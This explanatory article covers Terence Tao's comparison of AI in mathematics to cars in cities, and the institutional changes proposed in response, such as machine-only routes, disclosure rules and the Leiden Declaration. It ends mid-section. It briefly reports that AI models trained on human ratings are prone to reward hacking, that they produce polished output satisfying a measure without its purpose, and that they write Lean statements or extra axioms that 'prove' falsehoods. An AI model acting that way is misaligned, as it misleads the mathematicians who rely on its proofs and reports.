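# Terence Tao's comparison of AI in mathematics to cars in cities, and the institutional changes it implies

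## What Tao compared, and how mathematics checks and publishes proofs

On 18 March 2026 Terence Tao, a professor of mathematics at the University of California, Los Angeles, posted a five-part thread on the social network Mastodon comparing the effect of artificial intelligence (AI) and formalization on mathematics to the effect of the automobile on cities. Formalization means translating a mathematical statement and its proof into a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. Computers had by then begun both to find and to check proofs, and the thread was about how the rest of mathematics should respond, including its journals, its conferences, and the ways it trains people and gives credit. A month later, Tao said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that mathematicians would have to make "a lot of institutional changes, cultural changes".

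After one sentence on mathematics, the first post is a short history of transport. City streets before the automobile were narrow and suited people on foot, horses and carriages. Cars, buses and trams were faster and more powerful than anything before them, but they clogged those streets and pushed pedestrians out. Over time cities built roads, railways and freeways for vehicles alone. These let people travel long distances quickly, but they also brought sprawl, congestion, environmental damage and the decline of once-walkable neighbourhoods. People realized only late that solving these problems required thoughtful planning and social and legal rules for traffic, not just better cars or bulldozing old roads to make room for new ones. Planning and rules would let walkers and drivers share cities and each keep the benefits of their own way of getting about.

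In that post, Tao makes only one explicit match, between the automobile and the combination of AI and formalization. The other four posts extend the comparison to mathematics. The account of them here comes from *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, a 22 March news report in The Decoder. The table lists each match and its source.

| In the city | In mathematics | Origin of the match |
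|---|---|---|
| Cars, buses and trams | AI and formal proof | Tao, first post |
| Narrow old streets | Journals, conferences, mentoring, citations | Tao, as The Decoder reports |
| Refitting cars for old streets | Improving AI models until they write publishable papers | Tao, as The Decoder reports |
| Roads for vehicles only | Large problem sets with machine-checked answers; libraries of rough machine-made proofs | Tao, as The Decoder reports |
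| Urban planning | A new discipline of "AI planning" | Tao, as The Decoder reports |
| Pedestrians | Human mathematicians | Inferred from Tao's wish to keep mathematics "walkable" |
| Clogged streets | Journals and referees with more submissions than they can handle | Inferred |
| Traffic rules | Norms for using and disclosing AI | Inferred |

The Decoder summarizes four posts in a few paragraphs, so Tao may have drawn some of the inferred matches himself. The row on clogged streets combines what he said about congestion in the thread with what he said about a flood of submissions in an interview from the same month. The suggestion that the comparison would fit computer programming equally well comes from The Decoder, not Tao.

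### From a proof to a textbook

A theorem is a mathematical statement that has been proved, and a proof is a chain of reasoning that leads to it from agreed starting points, called axioms. Since the early twentieth century nearly all mathematicians have accepted the same axioms and rules of inference, so they can settle whether an argument is correct even when they disagree about whether it is interesting. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026), an essay Tao wrote with Tanya Klowden, who studies art, gives an example. In 2011 Edward Nelson believed he had shown that the Peano axioms, the basic rules of arithmetic, contradict one another. Although this claim was far from the mainstream, the dispute ended quickly, because critics pointed out a subtle flaw and Nelson accepted it and withdrew the claim.

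Most proofs reach other mathematicians as papers. The author submits the paper to a journal, whose editor asks a few specialists, called referees, to judge whether it is correct and worth publishing. Referees are volunteers and get little credit. A journal can also reject a correct paper. In December 2024, Tao reported on Mastodon that a journal had just rejected one of his papers as interesting but a poor fit, and that this happens to him once or twice a year.

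Refereeing is less thorough than an outsider might assume. According to Klowden and Tao, mistakes large and small are common in the published literature. Authors correct some of them in print, and specialists in the field pass on others by word of mouth. Plausible arguments often pass with minimal checking, while a surprising claim meets heavy scepticism even if it later turns out to be right. Experienced readers also rely on what Klowden and Tao call "smell". Well before reading line by line, they form an impression of whether the argument has a clear strategy and whether its difficult parts are where they would expect them. In some fields new papers routinely run past a hundred pages, and these tend to get a full check only when the result is prominent.

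Judging proofs by smell has worked reasonably well because people who lack good intuition usually write proofs with visible faults. AI models weaken that connection because they can present a basic error in flawless prose and typesetting. Klowden and Tao give the example of a claim that all odd numbers are prime (nine is three times three). A referee who relies on surface signs therefore has less evidence for judging an AI-written proof than a human one.

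Work on a proof continues after publication. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on a lecture at that summer's International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) divides problem-solving into five stages. First, someone finds a proof. Second, someone verifies it. Third, the authors explain it clearly enough for others to follow. Fourth, other mathematicians accept the result and begin to use it in their own work, with referees and editors as the gatekeepers. The fifth stage is what Tao calls canonicalization, in which the result enters the textbooks, in its natural generality and with "its right proof rather than its first proof". He considers this stage the slowest and most valuable, since many applications become possible only after it. Tao uses "digestion" as a general word for the work that follows the discovery of a proof, from exposition and refereeing to the textbook.

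### What a proof assistant checks

Proof assistants are designed for only one of those five stages, verification. Asterisk's *Automating Math* describes such a program as a programming language for mathematical proofs. The user writes the definitions, the statement and the argument as code, and the software checks that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. It can also suggest the next small step. Lean is currently the best known proof assistant, and others include Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq). The nonprofit Lean FRO develops Lean, according to *The Future of Mathematics*, a guest post on Tao's blog by the philosopher and mathematician Jeremy Avigad (2026).

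Lean requires a proof to spell out much smaller steps than a journal does. Early in 2026, a number theory project in which Tao takes part needed the fact that the natural logarithm of 2 equals 0.693147 to six decimal places. A referee would accept a pocket calculator's answer. In Lean, someone has to write the logarithm as an infinite series, choose where to cut it off, and prove a bound on the error from the missing terms. The project created a file of logarithms that Lean checks once and other files then import, much as mathematicians used printed tables in the seventeenth century.

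Formalizing proofs this way is practical only because mathematicians don't have to start each one from the axioms. They can build on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics that people have already formalized in Lean and reviewed. A new proof can use any definition or theorem in it, much as a program uses a software library. Klowden and Tao suggest that libraries of this kind could be successors to the work of Bourbaki, a group of mostly French mathematicians who tried in the twentieth century to write down the core of mathematics in one uniform style.

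Machine checking also lets strangers work together. In a 2024 Scientific American interview, *AI Will Become Mathematicians’ ‘Co-Pilot’*, Tao described how more than 20 people formalized his group's proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a statement about sets that grow very little when their elements are added together. They split the proof into many small steps, and each contributor wrote code for one of them. Tao did not need to trust the contributors or read their work line by line, because Lean would reject any invalid piece. His job was to keep the project on course.

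Lean certifies that a piece of code proves the formal statement written in that code. A person still has to check that the formal statement matches what its author meant. Klowden and Tao give the example of Fermat's last theorem, which says that for any whole number $n$ greater than 2 there are no natural numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ with $a^n + b^n = c^n$. The usual statement assumes that natural numbers start at 1. If the person or AI translating it lets them start at 0, then $0^3 + 1^3 = 1^3$ is a solution, and Lean will certify that Fermat's last theorem is false. In February 2026 Tao warned of a second loophole. Lean proofs normally rest on three standard axioms, and code that adds another can "prove" things by assuming them. He regarded a Lean proof as extremely strong evidence when people use the system correctly, but as possibly worthless when an AI has written both the proof and the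 formal statement without supervision by a Lean expert.

The other traditional drawback is labour. In March 2026 Klowden and Tao estimated that formalizing a proof takes five to ten times as long as writing it in the ordinary way, which is why few mathematicians bothered. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London took on formalizing the accepted proof of Fermat's last theorem, which fills about 130 pages over two papers, according to Science News' *Math long resisted a digital disruption. AI is poised to change that*. But by August Tao wrote that AI tools which formalize proofs automatically had significantly sped up verification in many cases.

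### The Erdős problems

Much of the early evidence on what happens when human mathematicians examine AI-made proofs comes from one website, Thomas Bloom's Erdős Problems. It collects about 1,100 problems from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996 and was famous for posing them. Anyone can look up a problem, see whether it is still open, find what others have written about it and submit a solution. Many of the problems are obscure. Erdős mentioned them once or twice, perhaps a few people tried them, and nobody wrote anything down.

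That made them a good target for AI. Tao recounted on Mastodon that over roughly two months around the start of 2026, the site received a flood of solutions from people, AI systems and mixtures of the two. Some were wrong and some repeated known work, but enough held up for the site to mark nearly 50 more problems as solved. In early February, submissions dropped almost to nothing. Tao thought that media interest might have faded, the easy problems might have run out, or a new contest called First Proof might have drawn enthusiasts away. About a month later, he leaned towards the second explanation. By then, three separate efforts had tried leading AI models on every problem in the collection and produced minor observations. In systematic tests, an AI tool solved a given problem perhaps 1 or 2 percent of the time.

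Those figures went out of date quickly. First Proof asks working mathematicians for research problems they have solved but never posted online, so that no model can have seen the answer. The organizers tested four AI systems on the second batch of ten problems, using models that were public in late May 2026, and had experts referee the results. Tao reports that at least one system produced an acceptable solution to seven of the ten, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

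By August, the Erdős site also held dozens of AI-generated submissions. Tao thought many of them were probably correct, but for a substantial number no expert had volunteered to check the argument and vouch for it, and several submitters had said they were not qualified to do so themselves. Klowden and Tao describe an earlier difficulty with AI search tools. Volunteers, including Tao, had used the tools to find existing literature on each problem and had posted summaries on the site. The tools then began to treat those summaries as authoritative, which made them worse at finding anything new.

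### Cheap ideas

Tao made a broader argument in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Terence Tao*, which The Decoder covered together with the thread. He said AI "has driven the cost of idea generation down to almost zero", much as the internet did for the cost of communication. People can now produce thousands of theories for a single scientific problem, so the bottleneck has moved to verifying the theories and working out which of them matter. Science built peer review to keep out weak ideas when they came from a limited number of amateurs. Scientists can debate one paper and reach a consensus in a few years, but they cannot do that for a thousand papers a day. Tao said AI-written submissions were already overwhelming reviewers at many journals, though he gave no figures.

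Tao's historical example was the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who believed that the five regular solids, fitted one inside another, explained the spacing of the planets. The theory was beautiful but off by about 10 percent. Kepler discovered the error only because Tycho Brahe had recorded the planets' positions for decades, ten times more precisely than anyone before him. Tao argued that people celebrate Kepler for his ideas and should also celebrate Brahe for making it possible to test them.

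A few weeks before the thread, Tao had put a similar thought into a rough formula. One might suppose that progress depends on the number of new ideas. He proposed that it depends instead on a product:

$$\text{(number of good new ideas)} \times \text{(signal-to-noise ratio of the idea pool)}$$

Suppose a field has 100 new ideas a year, of which 10 are good. If the ratio is read simply as the share of ideas that are good, multiplying it by the number of good ideas gives 10 × 0.1, or 1. If AI raises the total to 2,000 ideas, of which 20 are good, the field has twice as many good ideas, but the product falls to 20 × 0.01, or 0.2. The drop reflects how much time people spend on the bad ideas. Tao called the model a massive oversimplification, and it leaves out any improvement in sorting. If a filter could discard most of the 1,980 bad ideas with little effort, the result would be very different.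 This matters more for mathematics than for most fields, because a proof assistant such as Lean is such a filter, at least for correctness. Tao's remark about ideas being easy to produce was about science in general, where nothing like Lean exists.

Asked how much more productive AI had made him, Tao said the papers he writes now would take about five times as long without it, because they contain more code, pictures and numerical work, and a deeper search of the literature. A plot that once took hours now takes minutes, but in the past he would have left it out. If he wrote a paper today of the kind he wrote in 2020, AI would not save him much time. He still worked on the hardest part of a problem with pen and paper. AI had made his papers "richer and broader", in his words, but not necessarily deeper.

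This is one mathematician's estimate of his own work, and it describes the tools of early 2026. Tao's view of these tools had changed considerably by October, when he gave a public lecture at the California Institute of Technology. He had planned the talk more than a year earlier under the title "Machine Assisted Proof", and he changed much of it because of what had happened since. In the slides, *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) writes that people with access to the best models can now get solutions to many open problems that mathematicians had thought difficult, increasingly without special expertise. He calls the new situation proof abundance. Mathematicians had organized many of their institutions, traditions and incentives on the assumption that proofs would stay scarce.

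## Tao's case for separate machine routes and for planning

Tao's case for new institutions starts from what mathematicians have always gained from proving theorems besides the proofs themselves. In the March thread, as The Decoder summarizes it, he grants that people find proofs slowly but argues that the effort has valuable side effects. Researchers develop expertise, map the terrain around a problem, discover new research directions, and document instructive dead ends and detours. An AI-assisted proof can lead efficiently from hypothesis to result without producing any of these benefits.

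He gave a fuller version in a keynote at a Stanford conference, *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, whose transcript appeared in May 2026. He distinguished a project's explicit goal, such as proving a particular conjecture, from its implicit goals. These include connecting the proof to earlier work, learning which technique overcomes which difficulty, finding what to ask next, and making both the authors and their readers better at solving problems. Mathematicians had never needed to state these goals, because people who reach the explicit one tend to reach the others on the way. Tao compared AI tools to genies that grant a wish literally, leaving people to discover what else they had wanted.

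One of Tao's examples was a correct ten-page proof that Liam Price and a GPT model produced for one of the Erdős problems. A key lemma is Mertens's theorem, a standard result about prime numbers. A human author would just cite the theorem by name, but the AI-written text proves it without naming it, so a reader mistakes a small, familiar step for a core part of the argument.

The AI model doesn't gain expertise either. In the interview with Patel, Tao said that a new session starts with no memory of the last one, so the model brings no new skill to related problems. At most, the solution becomes a tiny part of the training data for the next generation of models.

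### Refitting cars for old streets

Journals expect some account of how the author arrived at a proof, and AI-assisted proofs contain almost none. An obvious remedy is to train AI models to supply that account, until they write papers that a journal would accept. Tao compares this to refitting cars for streets designed for people.

The Stanford keynote adds a reason why better papers would not solve the problem. Tao said that building faster and more efficient cars can make traffic worse and even reduce the network's total capacity. Moving one traveller is a different problem from moving a whole population. Similarly, a model that writes a publishable paper solves one author's problem but adds to the referees' workload.

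Tao also doubted that training could teach models to digest proofs. When an audience member asked about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings steer the model, his short answer was no. Models trained this way are prone to reward hacking, which means they learn to get good ratings without doing what the ratings were supposed to measure. They could produce papers that appear to explain a proof but stress the wrong parts. Some digestion also takes years, because mathematicians may see a paper's importance only when someone connects it to another field, and until then there is nothing to rate.

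The argument from capacity is the stronger of these. Tao's doubt about training is a prediction, and he expects AI exposition to improve considerably if the tools keep advancing. Capacity would still be a problem even if every AI paper were clear, as long as people had to read them all. For now, poor writing is a problem too. OpenAI released more than 700 research papers on 6 October. Frank Calegari (2026) writes in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, a guest post on Tao's blog, that they contain "some tremendous ideas" but are atrociously written. They also don't meet mathematicians' expectations about attribution, and some are wrong.

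### Two kinds of machine-friendly infrastructure

Tao instead proposes keeping the human routes and building new infrastructure for machines to complement them. His two examples in the thread were large mathematical challenges whose solutions a proof assistant checks, and automatically generated libraries of rough proofs that people then refine.

He had already run a project of the first kind, the Equational Theories Project, which he described at Stanford. It began about two years earlier with a list of more than 4,000 laws of algebra, such as the commutative law ($xy = yx$) and the associative law ($(xy)z = x(yz)$). Its goal was to determine, for every pair of laws, whether the first implies the second. An operation can be commutative without being associative, for instance, so the commutative law does not imply the associative law. This gave 22 million questions. A graduate student could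 settle most of them in about an hour each, but Tao said he did not have enough students for that many.

The participants settled all of them within three months. Conventional automated theorem provers, which predate modern AI, handled about 95 percent, and other methods brought the total to about 99 percent. Around 100 very hard cases needed people. Contributors formalized everything in Lean, and a public dashboard showed how many questions remained. The journals' limits did not apply because nobody had to write a narrative for each answer or referee it.

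Tao said that frontier AI models could by then solve 99.9 percent of the questions, with Lean proofs, but that they took about 30 minutes on each. At that rate, a single model would need 11 million hours, or more than 1,200 years, to work through the list. Even work set aside for machines therefore needs planning, and Tao recommends using the cheapest tools first and saving frontier models and human experts for what is left.

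The rough library depends on a distinction Tao drew in the same talk. In what he called "merely true" formalization, the only aim is to establish that a theorem holds, however ugly the code, and current AI tools suit that task. If the code must also be readable, reusable and consistent with the rest of a library such as Mathlib, Tao said, people still have to direct the work and give AI only small, well-defined pieces. A machine-made library would start with merely true proofs, and people would turn some of them into readable, reusable code.

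Explicit analytic number theory, where mathematicians work out the exact constants in theorems about primes, is a good candidate for a separate machine route. Improving one constant can improve many others, much as changing one cell in a spreadsheet updates the cells that depend on it. Tao considers this recalculation tedious and thinks AI could do it separately from human mathematics.

He also pointed out that because mathematics rewards whoever does something first, fewer people will volunteer to write a good formal proof once a messy one exists. Tao calls this the incentive gap. Those who do volunteer may be tempted to copy pieces of the messy version. A library of rough proofs therefore needs a way to reward people who improve them, or it could discourage the work it is meant to support.

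### What the idea-pool formula adds

The rough formula for progress that Tao posted on 23 February gives another reason for keeping the routes apart. If $G$ is the number of good ideas, $N$ is the total, and the signal-to-noise ratio is the share that are good, the formula becomes

$$G \times \frac{G}{N} = \frac{G^2}{N}.$$

In the earlier example, 10 good ideas in 100 scored 1 and 20 in 2,000 scored 0.2. Twenty good ideas in 400 would also score 1, so doubling the number of good ideas raises the score as long as the total grows less than fourfold, even if most of the added ideas are bad.

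If the extra 1,900 ideas, 10 of them good, go into a separate machine pool, the original pool still scores 1 and the machine pool scores $10^2/1900$, or about 0.05. The total is about 1.05, roughly five times the score of the mixed pool. If a proof assistant or some other filter then removes 1,800 of the bad ideas from the machine pool, 100 remain, 10 of them good. Merging the two pools then gives 20 good ideas in 200, and a score of 2. Tao proposes a similar order of work for the rough library, where machines produce and check in bulk before people take over a smaller, better selection.

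But under the formula, two separate pools never score less in total than the same ideas mixed together. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the scores are equal only if both pools have the same share of good ideas. The formula favours separation because it has no term for what people gain by mixing. Tao's experience suggests that this gain can be large. In the Polymath projects, which solved or improved results through open online collaboration, someone would need a lemma from a distant field and a stranger would recognize it. The formula therefore can't be used to decide how much contact the two routes should have.

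### AI planning

That decision would be made through "AI planning", which would aim to keep mathematics "walkable". In Tao's comparison, this means that people can explore it, learn it and contribute to it themselves.

Tao is more specific in the Stanford keynote, where he wants a clear division between parts of mathematics with unrestricted AI input, parts with some, and parts that are "pedestrian only". He told the audience that cars are wonderful, but that there were none in the lecture room for good reason.

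Two websites already illustrate the choice. The Erdős Problems site welcomes certain kinds of AI contribution, while MathOverflow, where mathematicians ask and answer research questions, is much more restrictive. Tao observed that the Erdős site had seen far more AI-assisted progress but also had a traffic jam, with about 20 AI contributions waiting for assessment where there used to be one or two. MathOverflow had neither the progress nor the jam. The sites differ in other ways too, so their policies may not explain the difference in results, but they show that communities can choose different mixtures.

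Education is the clearest case for a pedestrian zone. In his essay for the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao writes that AI use in training young mathematicians should be restricted quite tightly, because producing correct homework does not train anyone. Elsewhere, he wants mathematicians to define good practice before AI vendors do it for them. In the lecture the essay is based on, he said, "We set the rules on what's acceptable or not," according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*.

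Journals and teachers often can't tell whether someone used AI, whereas a car on a pedestrian street is easy to see. Klowden and Tao note that hostility to undisclosed use has led some researchers to hide it even more. Zones in mathematics would therefore depend heavily on honest disclosure. Tao does not offer a full programme for setting them up, but he points to the Leiden Declaration, a set of recommendations on AI and mathematics from June 2026, as a starting point.

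### From solving problems to writing textbooks

The Congress essay, dated 18 August, makes the case without the car analogy. Tao asks readers to assume that AI will reasonably soon be able to do a reasonable fraction of research-level mathematics at a reasonable cost. They need not believe this or want it. The assumption lets him set aside the argument over what AI can do and ask what mathematicians are trying to achieve.

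Tao lists several goals of mathematics, including solving problems, developing theories, understanding the world, sustaining a community and training its next generation. In the past, progress on one usually brought progress on the others. Someone solving a hard problem might invent a technique, researchers would form a group around it, students would learn it, and eventually the theory would turn out to have applications elsewhere. Mathematicians could therefore use progress on one or two goals as a stand-in for progress on all of them, and solved problems were a natural choice. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) describes solving an open problem as the easiest way to verify that work is both new and interesting.

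Such stand-ins are vulnerable to Goodhart's law, which in its popular form holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Tao gives two reasons why AI is especially likely to cause this problem. Generative AI optimizes for output that looks satisfactory, so it is unusually good at meeting a measure without achieving what the measure is meant to track. AI companies also have a financial interest in achievements they can easily demonstrate and quote, such as solved problems.

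Tao then makes five attempts to state what mathematicians want from problem-solving, numbered Goals 6.1 to 6.5. Each adds a stage to the pipeline because the previous one leaves something out.

| Goal | What it asks for | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | Solve as many open problems as possible | Many of the solutions are false |
| 6.2 | Also verify the solutions | Nobody understands the verified proofs |
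| 6.3 | Also explain them clearly | Other mathematicians do not take up the results |
| 6.4 | Also have the community digest and accept them | The results never reach the textbooks |
| 6.5 | Also work them into the definitive theory of the field | Tao leaves this open, labelling the goal "final attempt?" |

Attempts like Goal 6.1 caused trouble before AI. Tao says that every mathematician with a public email address receives a steady stream of supposed proofs of famous conjectures. AI makes the most difference in the step from Goal 6.2 to Goal 6.3, from verifying a proof to understanding it. Before AI, a person who found a proof nearly always understood it, so proofs were rarely verified without being understood.

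Tao thinks an explanation can also be too smooth. Human writing has what he calls "natural friction" at the points where the author struggled, which may appear as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma, a change of notation, or a paragraph that the author has clearly rewritten several times. Readers learn from these signs where to slow down, and they also pick up knowledge that nobody states outright. AI polishing usefully removes typos and clumsy phrasing, but it may also remove these signs, and the text is then hard to learn from even though it is easy to read.

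As an example, Tao reproduces a page from a 1991 paper by the analyst Jean Bourgain, covered in frustrated notes Tao wrote when he was much younger. By struggling through such papers, he learned how Bourgain thought, and he later sought them out. This is good evidence that difficult writing can teach a determined reader. But Tao went on to win the Fields Medal, and the example leaves out anyone who gave up on the same page. It also does not rule out instructing an AI to mark the hard steps.

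The later stages are harder to automate. Authors can encourage other mathematicians to accept a result, but can't accept it on their behalf. Tao would let journals use AI to screen out submissions with missing attribution or incoherent exposition, but he does not believe human referees can be removed. He thinks AI can do least to speed up the move into textbooks, which requires broad agreement on the right way to present a subject.

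If proofs became abundant, backlogs would form all along the pipeline. Proofs would arrive faster than people could verify them, and verified proofs would accumulate faster than anyone could write them up readably. Referees would receive more well-written papers than they could review, and textbooks would fall behind published results. Speeding up one stage would mostly move the queue to the next. The comparison with cars leads to the same conclusion, since faster cars do little for a road network whose capacity is limited by something other than their speed.

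### The expert-talk rule

Tao's most concrete proposal is a rule of thumb that authors should not publish a result unless they can convincingly show that they could give a clear, correct, expert-level talk on it, with proper attribution. He considers a proof incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even if a computer has verified it.

The rule makes human understanding a condition of publication and leaves the work of reaching it to the people submitting. At Stanford, Tao paraphrased a typical message to the Erdős site, in which the sender has a proof from an AI model, has no time to check the details, and would be grateful for comments. Under the rule, that sender would first have to study the proof or find a co-author who had. The number of papers could then grow only as fast as the number of people able to explain them.

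If the rule applied everywhere, it would seem to forbid the libraries of rough machine-made proofs that Tao also wants, because nobody could give a talk on most of their contents. The two proposals fit together if the rule governs journals, which are the footpaths in the comparison, and the libraries have their own rules. The Equational Theories Project suggests how this might work. No one could speak about each of its 22 million answers, but its organizers can explain the project, its methods and its hardest cases.

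### The human-centred premise

The essay assumes that human understanding is worth protecting, a position Klowden and Tao argued for in March. They see AI as a natural continuation of the tools people have always made for creating, organizing and sharing ideas, and believe its development and use must remain centred on people. In mathematics, they fear a flood of AI-generated papers that are correct and new but build no intuition in their authors or readers. They call such proofs "odorless" because they lack the surrounding material that an experienced reader uses to judge an argument: why it works, whether it extends to other settings, and how someone might have thought of it.

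Klowden and Tao's premise does not depend on AI remaining worse than people. They consider a distant future in which AI equals or exceeds human experts in every practical respect, and they reject three responses to it. The first is to treat mathematics as the manipulation of symbols, so that it no longer matters who does it. They object that this does not help to motivate students or choose what to study. The second is to insist that human thought has some special quality no machine can share, which they expect to become harder to defend as machines improve. The third is to hand intellectual work over to machines entirely, which risks leaving people unable to monitor or even understand the systems they depend on.

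Klowden and Tao find a better precedent in chess. Grandmasters have been unable to beat the best engines for decades, yet people still play, and they use engines to train and to test old theories. Klowden and Tao also draw an analogy with Copernicus. After astronomers learned that the Earth has no privileged place in the universe, people still cared about it more than about other planets. Similarly, people could accept that human intelligence is one kind among several and still give priority to human understanding.

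The idea that mathematics exists to produce understanding is older than current AI. Collas (2026) quotes the mathematician William Thurston stating it in 1994 and adds that this view makes researchers conservative about adopting new tools. The view is a value judgement, and someone who only wants to know which statements are true need not share it.

For such a person Tao has a more practical argument. He said in his Congress lecture that engineers and physicists want textbooks rather than recent papers from the leading journals, and that a theory gets into textbooks only after mathematicians have digested it. He added that AI owes much of its success in mathematics to the mature theories in those textbooks. In the October post announcing *Math 2.0*, Tao described a future in which AI tools sustain both the mathematical community and the role of understanding in "advancing and aligning" real-world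 applications. Unlike the appeal to values, this argument could turn out to be wrong. It would be much weaker if AI systems learned to build and apply mature theories without people.

### Whether the finder must supply the side effects

At least one benefit of human proving, explanation, can come from someone other than the person who finds the proof, which weakens Tao's case. An audience member at Stanford mentioned Szemerédi's theorem. Its first proof was complicated and opaque, and mathematicians celebrated later proofs because they were more illuminating. Tao agreed that the first person to prove a theorem is often not the best placed to explain it. He concedes the same point in his expert-talk rule, which allows people to publish a proof found by AI as long as they have come to understand it.

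A formal proof may be easier to analyze than an ordinary paper. In the interview with Patel, Tao explained that Lean identifies each step precisely, so a reader can study one lemma at a time and separate the routine ones from the unfamiliar one that contains the key idea. He expects whole professions to develop in which mathematicians remove parts of giant machine-made proofs to see what is essential and look for more elegant versions. Something similar was already happening on the Erdős site. After an AI produced a proof and some 3,000 lines of code to verify it, people had other AI systems summarize the argument and then wrote their own proofs. Tao said he was not as worried as some others about an incomprehensible proof of a famous conjecture, because people can analyze a proof extensively once it exists. He acknowledged that some problems may have no illuminating proof. Every known proof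 of the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map, still relies on a computer to check a great many cases.

New directions can also come from a machine's proof. Amit Sahai (2026), in *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, reports that AI systems are already producing "beautiful new ideas" that go well beyond quick versions of arguments a strong researcher would know. Calegari, as noted, found tremendous ideas in badly written papers. Their accounts suggest that an AI proof may contain ideas for further research even when its text doesn't highlight them. Sahai also warns that mathematicians won't be able to keep up.

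Only the finder of a proof, however, has the record of dead ends. Tao complains that current AI tools reveal little about how they reach a proof, especially when the model is a company's secret. But people have not kept this record well either. Klowden and Tao observe that the published literature concentrates on successful proofs at the expense of the process behind them, and Tao said at Stanford that talks on mathematical achievements are usually polished success stories. He valued the Polymath projects partly because the work was public and graduate students could watch attempts fail. A company that published the full working of its models could in principle leave a better record than most human authors.

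Nobody can acquire skill on someone else's behalf. The University of Washington's *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research* describes how doctoral students spend years on the details of technical arguments. This teaches them to recognize when an approach is promising, when they are on the wrong track, and what makes a direction worth pursuing. A student who asks an AI for the proof misses that training.

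Even so, the effort does not have to go into discovering new results. Tao learned from Bourgain by struggling with proofs that Bourgain had already found. Windows on Theory points out that universities routinely teach undergraduates general relativity and quantum mechanics, which took brilliant people centuries to reach. AI assistance does not always remove the effort either. In February, Tao described how Rado Kirov had spent several months teaching himself Lean by working through exercises from Tao's analysis textbook by hand. Kirov then used an AI coding tool to formalize three sections' worth in a weekend, keeping notes on the pitfalls. Tao thought that with the right workflow such tools could improve people's understanding of formalization. But Kirov had already learned to formalize by hand, so his experience is weak evidence of how a beginner who starts with the tool would do.

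The remaining side-effects argument is mainly about numbers and rewards. People can explain an AI's proof, find its best ideas and learn from it, but each of them needs time and a reason to spend it. Tao made the same point in his reply about Szemerédi's theorem. He said that the capacity to digest proofs used to roughly match the capacity to produce them. If there are now 10 or 100 results of that stature and only one Timothy Gowers or Ronald Graham to digest them, there will be a traffic jam however good the proofs are.

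Separate roads would keep some of that traffic away from journals, but they would not create more people to explain the results. In *If math is more than proof*, Grant Sanderson (2026), who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, proposes that mathematicians define a "motivated explanation" and give new and compelling ones academic credit similar to what they have given for proofs of open problems. On that view, mathematics needs to change what it rewards at least as much as it needs new roads.

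## The case for rules within existing journals and societies

Mathematicians could change what they reward without building new infrastructure. Universities, funders, journals and learned societies already decide what counts as a contribution, and one view is that they can absorb AI by agreeing on common rules. In Tao's comparison, these would be traffic rules for the existing streets. They would set out what users of AI must disclose and who is liable when something goes wrong. Rules cost less than new infrastructure, and these institutions can adopt them immediately because they already have authority over mathematicians.

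Tao agrees with much of this. He quotes several of the rules below with approval in his Congress essay, and he has signed or hosted on his blog most of the public statements that followed. He differs mainly in emphasis, because he expects mathematics to need new infrastructure as well.

### The Leiden Declaration

The fullest set of proposed rules came out of a conference at the Lorentz Center in Leiden in September 2025. About 60 people from 10 countries attended, including mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and historians. A working group of 16 spent the next eight months drafting a text and collecting comments. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist of AI who helped write it, recalled in Gizmodo's *A new declaration warns AI could threaten the foundations of mathematics* that the process "tested everyone's patience". The group published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial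 Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026) on 2 June 2026.

The International Mathematical Union (IMU), which organizes the Congress, endorsed the Leiden Declaration. The IMU's secretary general, Christoph Sorger, wrote that he did not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence of it. Gizmodo counted more than 130 signatories in its report, and the declaration's *Signatories* page later listed 4,487.

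The drafters start from values they think most mathematicians share. Proofs should give certainty and show why something is true. Named people should take credit for a result and answer for its correctness. Nobody should need secret knowledge or a company's equipment to follow an argument. From these values, they derive 23 recommendations: 11 for individual mathematicians, 8 for mathematical organizations and non-profit funders, and 4 for policymakers. The table shows what they ask of the profession on the points most relevant here.

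| Subject | Individual mathematicians | Mathematical organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Include a section in each paper on the tools and computing resources used | Lead the writing of guidelines on disclosure |
| Attribution | Actively look for the work a result depends on, and admit in the paper where the search failed | Draft model licences that protect authors' rights, including over AI training |
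| Reviewing | Give complete references and, where feasible, formal proofs; disclose any AI use when refereeing | Set extra checks for AI-assisted results, such as a human account of the central arguments |
| Authorship | Credit people only, and take full responsibility for correctness | Write rules on who can be an author, and insist on peer-reviewed publication |

Policymakers should consult experts instead of relying on press releases, strengthen authors' legal protections, regulate the AI industry and pay for public computing.

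The rule on responsibility is probably the easiest to apply. If a paper contains a false lemma or an invented reference, its authors are responsible whether the mistake came from an AI model, a student or their own tiredness, so an editor doesn't need to find out which tool they used. Disclosure is harder to enforce, like Tao's pedestrian zones, because authors can hide their use of AI. Tao writes that covert use should be avoided at all costs. The Declaration contains no penalties, and its drafters leave professional organizations to add their own provisions.

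### Riehl's proposal for AI-written proofs

The drafters want organizations to insist on formal verification "when appropriate", but don't say when that is. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, had proposed a much stricter rule in 2025, under which mathematicians would not accept an AI-generated text as a proof until a proof assistant had verified it. She wanted to protect the literature from "vibe proving", in which people use AI to produce convincing mathematical text that may be wrong. That November, Buzzard (2025) brought her proposal to the Lean community's forum by posting one of her slides in *Discussion: AI-written mathematical proofs*.

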